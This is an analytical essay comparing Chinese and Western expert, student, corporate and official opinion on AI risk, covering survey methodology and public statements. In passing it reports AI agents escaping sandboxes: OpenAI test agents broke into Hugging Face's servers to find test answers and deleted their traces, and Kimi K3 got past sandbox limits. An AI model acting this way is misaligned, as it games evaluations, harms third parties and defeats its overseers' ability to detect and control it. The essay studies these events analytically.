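Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, half the respondents estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half estimated the number of years until its probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. Zeng and Sun asked respondents to choose from dates that ran past 2120, which may have made distant dates seem more reasonable than an open question would have.

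The two teams also asked about different things. HLMI is defined by what machines can do and at what cost, so a machine with no inner life could qualify. Zeng and Sun's definition of strong AI did not mention consciousness either, but some respondents in the 2021 survey gave it as a reason for their doubt. Someone who expected machines to outperform all human workers by 2050 but never to feel anything might have chosen a late date or none. But HLMI is the harder standard in one respect, because machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people, while Zeng and Sun's AGI only needs to match them.

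The samples also differed. Everyone surveyed in 2016 had written machine-learning papers, and 67 percent said progress in their field had been faster in the second half of their careers. Most of Zeng and Sun's respondents had no such experience. Their respondents in AI produced almost the same total as everyone else, but that total does not show whether the two groups agreed on dates. A broader range of experts does not always give a later forecast. Walsh surveyed AI and robotics experts of many kinds and got a result close to that of the 2016 survey.

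Emigration could skew the figures in either direction. Researchers who left China for leading American laboratories may have left because they expected rapid progress, in which case those who stayed would give later dates. But the emigrants also worked among North Americans, whose forecasts for HLMI were half a century later. If colleagues influence one another, researchers who stayed in China might have given even earlier dates. The surveys cannot distinguish these possibilities because they report where people studied, not where they work.

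The five years between the surveys explain very little. The worldwide forecast moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and most of the later change came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. However, the 2021 answers record opinion before language models became famous, and many of the respondents have probably changed their minds since.

Machine-learning researchers educated in Asia have probably expected human-level machines somewhat earlier than their colleagues, as surveys found in both 2016 and 2023. The surveys are only weak evidence that the same is true of researchers who work in China. The few individual forecasts from inside the country, most of them between the mid-2030s and mid-2040s, are consistent with it, but people who volunteer a date may not be typical.

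### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

In April 2024 two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua, about half at each. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, the researchers recruited students through Treehole, a set of online forums open only to current students. Each student received 3 to 20 yuan, and about 60 percent were men.

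The students were much less worried than the 2021 respondents. Only 17 percent agreed that AI might threaten human existence, and 64 percent disagreed. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put AI with the wrong aims last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Half thought AI would eventually be more intelligent than people, and a third thought it would not.

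These results don't show that concern collapsed between 2021 and 2024, because the surveys asked different questions. Zeng and Sun asked whether *strong AI* poses an existential risk, which invites people to assume that such a machine exists. The students answered about AI in general. A student who doubted that AI would ever surpass people had little reason to fear extinction, but might have answered differently about a machine that had already surpassed them.

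The students' answers also depended on what they were comparing. Among about eight harms from AI, including bias, misinformation and political tension, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance. But AI seemed a minor concern when the alternative was nuclear war.

Like the 2021 respondents, the students were optimistic but cautious. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, while 43 percent opposed one. About 61 percent did not believe that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

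These results come from students at two elite universities and are not evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think. Some of these students will go on to run laboratories and ministries, but most students have never trained a large model, and the sample was not limited to those studying computing. Students at Tsinghua, the more science-focused of the two universities, were less inclined to think AI would surpass human intelligence, which suggests that more technical students are not necessarily more impressed by AI.

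### What a better survey would ask, and of whom

A survey of what Chinese researchers expect would have to include people who work in China and record where they studied. It could measure the effect of emigration by comparing three groups: researchers educated and working in China, those educated in China but working abroad, and those working abroad with no Chinese education. If the second group answered like the first, education or upbringing would be the more likely explanation for early dates. If it answered like the third, the workplace would matter more.

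A survey of Chinese AI researchers should send individual invitations that do not reveal its subject, as AI Impacts does, rather than use a public link. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) checked the 2023 survey for bias in who took part and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Such a check is impossible with an open link on WeChat.

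A survey needs about 385 answers from each group to estimate the share who hold an opinion to within five percentage points. AI Impacts had response rates of 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. At those rates, the organisers would have to invite between 2,600 and 3,900 people per group. They should also split each group between several versions of a question, which would require more invitations.

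The organisers would randomly assign respondents to different versions of the survey. Some would answer about tasks and others about occupations, and some would give years and others probabilities. Everyone would use the same definition, and translators would turn the Chinese version back into English to check that the translation had not introduced any suggestion of consciousness. A separate question could ask whether respondents think a machine must be conscious to count as strong AI. Another could ask which route they expect to succeed, since someone who expects it to be an artificial brain and someone who expects it to be language models could give the same date for unrelated reasons.

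A follow-up survey should ask respondents how probable they think the danger is, instead of asking for a yes or no. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 percent, and the average was about 18 percent. We can't tell whether Zeng and Sun's 68.41 percent reflects more or less worry than those estimates. The follow-up should also ask whether people should develop HLMI now, only after scientists have shown how to control it, or never.

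Some researchers may hesitate to give an alarming answer, even anonymously, when the government wants rapid development. A survey can reduce this problem by showing each person a list of statements and asking only how many they agree with. Half the respondents see an extra statement about extinction. The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share who agree with that statement, and no one has to reveal their own answer to it.

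Even a perfect survey would measure only what experts believe about the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived yet. It also cites a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed widely on a narrower question. A quarter of them put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. If survey organisers also asked for a dozen forecasts that could be checked within two or three years, they could see which respondents predict well and give their AGI dates more weight.

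Company researchers would be the hardest to reach. AI Impacts thinks its latest results probably under-represent people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds names. In China, the organisers could look for company researchers in the author lists of the technical reports that companies release with their models.

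## Are Chinese researchers less worried than Western figures?

The most outspoken Chinese academics are about as worried as their Western counterparts. The heads of Chinese AI companies sound much less worried than the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, although American executives also disagree with one another. People often miss this when they compare an American chief executive with a Chinese official. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry would probably talk about AI differently even if they came from the same country, because their jobs are so different.

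### Senior academics

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, puts the danger at 10 to 20 percent, but reports differ on what the figure measures. Zhong Yan (2026), writing on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, reports it as the chance that AI completely escapes human control. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Extinction is the worse outcome, since people could lose control of AI and still survive.

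Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Zhang Bo do not give the risk as a percentage, but Zeng describes a danger at least as severe as the one Hinton warns of. On 4 July 2026 Zeng, who by then held a chair at Renmin University, told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them extinct "has always existed", according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). The remark suggests that he still sees some risk of extinction in the short term, as he did at the United Nations in 2023.

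| Researcher | Danger | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Existential risk; intelligent models will deceive people | AGI is coming sooner than people anticipated | Legally agreed levels of capability that trigger tests and, if necessary, delays |
| Zeng Yi | Human extinction | Short term and long term | A slightly slower pace and a strong international body |
| Zhang Bo | Loss of control if machines surpass people | No date | Evaluation, supervision and law |
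| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20 percent chance of losing control, or of extinction | Congress has "maybe a year" to act | Legislation |
| Yoshua Bengio | Large-scale attacks using AI, with loss of control as a wider risk | Some state-level cyberattack methods may spread within a year | The same as Yao's |
| Yann LeCun | Fear of an AI takeover is mostly misplaced | No date | A workable engineering route to safe AI |

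Yao and Bengio both signed the London declaration of April 2026, Tsinghua AIR reported, so they endorse the same remedy. Either may privately want stricter measures, because a joint text includes only what its signatories could agree on.

None of the Chinese academics has set a deadline comparable to Hinton's. The London declaration's one-year forecast is about when a capability will spread, rather than when it will be too late to act. Politics may explain the difference. When Hinton says that Congress has a year left, he criticises politicians whom Americans criticise every day. A Chinese professor who set a public deadline for Beijing would be suggesting that the Party might fail.

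Chinese and Western figures are closer on remedies. Zeng told *People's Daily* that one country might create the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would require global cooperation. In the Chinese text of the interview, Peng and Zeng (2026), he calls for an efficient international body with the power to carry out its decisions. That is more ambitious than anything Zhang Bo has recommended, so Chinese academics who accept the danger still disagree about how much to change.

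Western figures' views vary more than Chinese researchers' views. According to Zhong, LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks people who expect AI to take over the world are largely projecting human behaviour onto machines. LeCun is less worried than Zhou Zhihua, the Nanjing University professor who sees no need to build self-conscious machines but agrees that they might replace people. Hinton's opinion is much closer to Zeng's than to LeCun's.

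These six people are not a representative sample of their professions, because journalists quote those who speak out. That bias is probably stronger in the West. Kevin Xu, who runs an American hedge fund, told AFP that the two countries have more similarities than differences on AI safety, but that in China the issues "don't get litigated or go viral in public". Western newspaper readers will therefore hear much more about quarrels between Hinton and LeCun than about disagreements at Tsinghua.

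### Company leaders

The gap between Chinese and Western company leaders is much larger. In 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Chan (2026) points out in *China is scared of AI* that the founders of Chinese AI companies do not issue warnings like this.

In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI's capabilities were outpacing its safeguards. He wanted companies, the United States and other democracies to coordinate on slowing down, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. According to Chan, Chinese companies are trying to move faster to narrow the gap with American models.

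Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, but *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that a transcript leaked from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that he is devoted to building AGI. Tang Jie of Zhipu has made safety one of his company's priorities, alongside models that train themselves. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot thinks fear should not stop progress. Of the three, only Tang has stated a remedy, which is to strengthen safety measures as models become more capable.

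American executives disagree about the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, think it is exaggerated and oppose a slowdown, according to the Chinese science writer Fang Zhouzi (2026). But in November Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. He thought humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences. Wang and Zuckerberg disagree with each other more than the three Chinese founders do.

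Tencent's Yao Shunyu comes closest to an American-style warning. In November 2026, he worried that models would soon be able to help cause biological harm. But that danger comes from people misusing AI, and he has been relaxed about systems that improve themselves. According to jacquesthibs, he called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. In his view, they expect the Americans to deal with the hard problems of security and alignment, and to be able to build on the results. If he is right, a founder could take the danger seriously and still see no need to talk about it.

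That plan is weak because Chinese companies can borrow a safety method only if the Americans find and publish one, and the method must also work on models that anyone may download and modify. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, at Britain's AI Security Institute. A company that is six months behind the Americans in capability will face the same problems six months after they do.

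Company leaders in the two countries differ more in what they say than in what they do. According to Chan, the leading American companies are intensely focused on recursive self-improvement, even as they warn about it. Zhipu is pursuing it too, with fewer warnings. Fang quotes the chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, who compared AI companies talking about danger to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming. The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, who is asking for limits on his own product, but his warnings also advertise how powerful it is.

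### What happened after Amodei's call

The autumn of 2026 was an unusually good time to gauge Chinese opinion because it followed a real accident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

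Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Chinese state media and the foreign ministry responded within two days. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports their responses. The *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". *China Daily* described the agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody's interests.

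All three replies criticised the Americans' plan or their motives, but none denied that AI could escape human control. The *Global Times* even claimed that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, had called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. Officials who dismiss Amodei's warnings as fearmongering may therefore share some of his fears.

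China's AI scientists said less about the proposal than its officials did. Among senior computer scientists, Gao Wen gave the clearest reply. He said in December that development is paramount, but even he wanted restrictions on systems that can rewrite their own goals. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP that both countries were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks. But Sun studies international security, so his comment is evidence of what Chinese foreign-policy scholars think.

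Fang, who is not an AI researcher either, stood between the two camps. He attributed belief in extinction to too much science fiction and said that present AI is not truly intelligent. But he considered a disaster from loss of control increasingly likely, because AI can now write programs and companies want it to develop its own successors without human judgement. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction may therefore still want strict controls.

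Zeng had already recommended a slightly slower pace in an interview that first appeared in People's Daily on 9 January 2026, eight months before Amodei's essay. A leading Chinese scientist was therefore able to make a recommendation similar to Amodei's in the Party's main newspaper, at a time when no American company stood to gain from it.

The scientists' relative silence in September is hard to interpret. After the foreign ministry spoke of fearmongering, any Chinese professor who agreed with Amodei would have seemed to contradict the ministry. Zeng's statements in January and July are better evidence of Chinese scientific opinion than his colleagues' relative silence.

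Companies responded mainly through their plans. That month, Zhipu said it would spend much of its new funding on its next models and on a system for training them automatically. The announcement was probably not aimed at Amodei, but it shows how little effect his call had on Zhipu.

### The Qiushi article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published an article on the difficulties of governing AI internationally. The byline is Qing Yuan, with no post or institution. This could be a pen name, since the journal published a commentary on AI in July under the name "Wen Ping", which Sinocism, a newsletter on China, identifies as a pen name.

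Qing Yuan (2026) gives the famous warning in a single sentence. Qing writes that advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there may even be major risks "that threaten human survival". The article qualifies "risks" with the ambiguous term *anquan*, but the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear.

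This sentence follows mentions of forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and weapons that speed up decisions in war. Qing Yuan argues that all of these dangers cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. Extinction is the most extreme example in an argument for international cooperation.

Much of the article concerns China's complaints about the existing order. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan, a few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of venture investment in the industry. The article condemns export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. Its remedies include using AI to speed up regulation, and jacquesthibs notes that it does not call for a slowdown.

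Chinese AI scientists have said little publicly about the article. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers objected to the translation. The article uses 智能爆发, which they understand more loosely as an "intelligence burst". Chinese translators of Western books usually write 智能爆炸, which refers to a literal explosion. The looser translation makes the process sound less like runaway self-improvement, but it barely softens the article's sentence about conflicting goals and human survival.

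The larger dispute is whether the article signals a change of policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion. Three days after the article appeared, Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of the meeting adds few details. The article might have been meant to prepare readers for such an agreement.

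Its content was less new than its place of publication. In 2024, China's internet regulator said in guidance that nobody could rule out AI that copies itself, acquires resources and competes with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then said that one of the guidance's principles was meant to guard against threats to "human survival and development". In July 2026, Zhong said on *Qiushi*'s website that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk. That month, as MIRI records, Xi called for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control".

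Other publications, by contrast, suggest less worry. In a June essay in *Qiushi*'s sister journal, Yang Jianlei (2026) blamed panic about machines replacing people on a poor understanding of the technology, and described AI as a tool without independent consciousness or values. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, published by Global Times in late November, ridiculed an American prediction that China would soon panic about AI and praised Chinese discussion as more clear-eyed.

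If Beijing had adopted the article's warning as policy, we would expect it to reappear in a speech by Xi or in a regulation with consequences for companies. Xi's speech in July mentioned loss of control, a milder idea than a threat to human survival. For now, the article is good evidence that an author can raise the possibility of extinction in the Party's most authoritative journal, but weak evidence that the government will change what it does. It could still help researchers such as Zeng by making the subject safer to discuss.

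### Scarce chips and a distant takeoff

Chan thinks Chinese companies and policymakers worry less because they expect the takeoff, the point at which AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, to be a long way off. They have less computing power than the Americans and see slower progress around them, which makes a takeoff hard to imagine.

Rodriguez, in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, says the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. If a leading company's computing power grows tenfold a year, China is about 14 months behind in computing power. But the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, so Chinese companies have less reason to feel remote from the frontier than their shortage of chips suggests.

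Many Chinese researchers also tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, according to Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI whom Thompson quotes. She suggests that each country's vision of AGI reflects what it already has, which is factories in China and chips in America. People who expect AI to develop slowly are likely to expect more time to correct mistakes.

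Belief in a distant takeoff explains lower concern among founders and officials better than among academics. Zhang Ya-Qin expects AGI in ten or twenty years and still compares its risks to those of nuclear weapons. In international surveys, researchers educated in Asia expected human-level machines earlier than others did, the opposite of what we would see if they generally believed takeoff was distant.

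It also explains only why Chinese companies don't expect to cause a catastrophe themselves. A takeoff in California could endanger people in Beijing even if no Chinese laboratory were within ten years of one. Chinese officials seem to recognize this, since the accidents they most often cite involved American models.

### The same risks in a different order

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told CNA that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks", though he thinks they differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". He told AFP that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and ultimately manageable, rather than as a "god-in-a-box".

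There is good evidence that experts agree. The London declaration is one example. Samm Sacks (2026), an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, describes another in the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*. In September, a report linked to China's internet regulator covered risks ranging from attacks on power and transport to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and recommended testing systems before release. She thinks a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European document.

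The difference in priorities is clearest in an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the day after Amodei's. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen's top concerns were "public-opinion wars" and "cognitive warfare" by hostile forces. He also worried about AI that finds weaknesses in computer systems or helps foreign spies collect data. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction.

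But a minister responsible for catching spies in any country would probably put spies near the top. Chen's essay is therefore weaker evidence about China in general than it seems, and it is almost no evidence of what Chinese computer scientists think.

Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every accident and every mathematical success into a story about approaching AGI, whereas Chinese leaders judge each new piece of evidence without assuming that AGI is approaching. If he is right, enough evidence could make Chinese leaders much more worried, and their reaction to the Hugging Face attack suggests that this has begun to happen to some of them.

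The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, contrasts control with safety in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (September 2026). The two aims overlap a good deal. A government that wants to be able to stop any AI system and a scientist who fears extinction will both support monitoring, tests and shutdown procedures. China's rules of May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents, which would serve both aims.

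The two aims conflict when an AI obeys its owner perfectly, because such a system is under control but can still help its owner spread propaganda or attack another country. They can also compete for resources, since an engineer who spends a week filtering political answers cannot spend that week checking whether the model deceives its testers.

Tse's explanation is also limited, because how people rank a risk is part of how much they worry about it. Someone who ranks extinction tenth will devote less time and money to it than someone who ranks it first, even if both list the same risks. Tse also leads an organisation that promotes cooperation between China and other countries, and so has some reason to emphasise agreement.

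### Money and careers

A ChinaTalk writer who used to live in Beijing met talented people there who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time, but few of them could. The writer says worrying about AI can be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London but is more of a hobby in China. On this view, China has enough people who worry about AI but almost no independent institutions that can employ them.

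ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give 250 to 600 million dollars a year to AI safety, while independent work in China has "basically no money". Chinese charities received about 21 billion dollars in 2023, compared with 557 billion in the United States, or 27 times as much. Dividing the Western figure for AI safety by 27 gives 9 to 22 million dollars a year. That would be enough for several small institutes, so the smaller size of Chinese philanthropy does not explain the lack of money.

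The law probably explains more. The Charity Law of 2016 places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a law on foreign organisations from the same year made it much harder to receive money from abroad. Donors mostly support causes the state already approves of, such as health and education. A Chinese billionaire who wanted to found an independent institute on human extinction would need official tolerance as well as money.

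State institutions fill some of the gap, but safety is only part of their work. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research, also develops more capable models. The ChinaTalk writer argues that Western nonprofits can spend years on an idea that governments and large companies don't yet consider important, and that a state-centred system makes this difficult.

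All this convincingly explains why China has fewer full-time researchers and campaigners on AI risk, but it doesn't explain the opinions of people who already have secure positions. Yao and Zeng don't need a grant from an American billionaire to speak, and Liang could afford to fund an institute himself if he thought it urgent.

Funding may also make the West sound more worried than its average researcher is. Donors pay some people to study AI catastrophe and publish their findings, and journalists quote them. The danger may deserve that attention, but the number of Western warnings depends partly on how many people are paid to do this work.

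### Slowing down as containment

Many Chinese commentators suspect that American calls for caution are a way to keep China behind. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's statement that a key part of slowing down was to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". Amodei thought a larger lead would give democracies room to be careful, but a reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that his plan required China to stay behind.

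Trump encouraged the same conclusion when he answered a question about the proposed slowdown by saying that America was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. Sun told AFP that China fears others may use "security" to restrict its development, and Chen made a similar complaint about technology controls in the essay.

This explanation fits the timing and tone of the official replies well. It also predicts that Chinese authors might accept the danger but reject the American remedy, as Qing Yuan did in one article. The Americans can't refute the suspicion just by being sincere, because a slowdown on Amodei's terms would still leave China behind.

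The dispute with the United States over advanced chips cannot explain doubts that are older than it. Tan Tieniu was criticising predictions of robot rule in 2018, four years before the United States introduced its broad chip controls. Nor does the dispute make every slowdown unacceptable, since Zeng recommended a slower pace in an interview with *People's Daily*. He did, however, praise China's own proposals for governing AI and place a particular responsibility on advanced countries, and a slower pace is easier to recommend in Beijing if it seems to apply mostly to Americans.

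### Culture and confidence in the state

The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) contrasts a Chinese view of AI as part of nature with the apocalyptic fears of the West. Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction had deeply shaped the people who build AI in the West. But his examples are stories about a utopia after AGI, which would better explain why American engineers expect AI to change everything than why some of them expect it to kill them.

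National culture is the weakest of these explanations. Zeng and Zhou Zhihua grew up in the same country but disagree about whether to worry now. Hinton and LeCun disagree too, though both were born in Europe and spent much of their careers in North America. A cultural explanation would also have to account for the 2021 Chinese survey, in which more than two thirds of respondents said strong AI would pose an existential risk. Official Chinese writing about loss of control changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026, much faster than attitudes to nature usually change.

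Industry culture is a more plausible explanation. Chan says that fear of extinction is not part of Chinese tech culture, and a young engineer at DeepSeek probably hears it discussed less often than one at Anthropic. But this difference may result from the other causes, since colleagues have less reason to discuss a danger that their employers consider distant and that hardly anyone pays them to study.

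The New York Times also describes a more practical source of calm, the belief that Beijing could cut the power, shut down the internet and arrest the people responsible if an AI went rogue. China's government has more power to do this than most, and in 2023 it kept chatbots off the market for months while it finished its rules.

Those powers are useful only once somebody has noticed the problem. According to Fang, the OpenAI model deleted the traces of its attack in July, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, and Beijing cannot cut the power to copies running in other countries.
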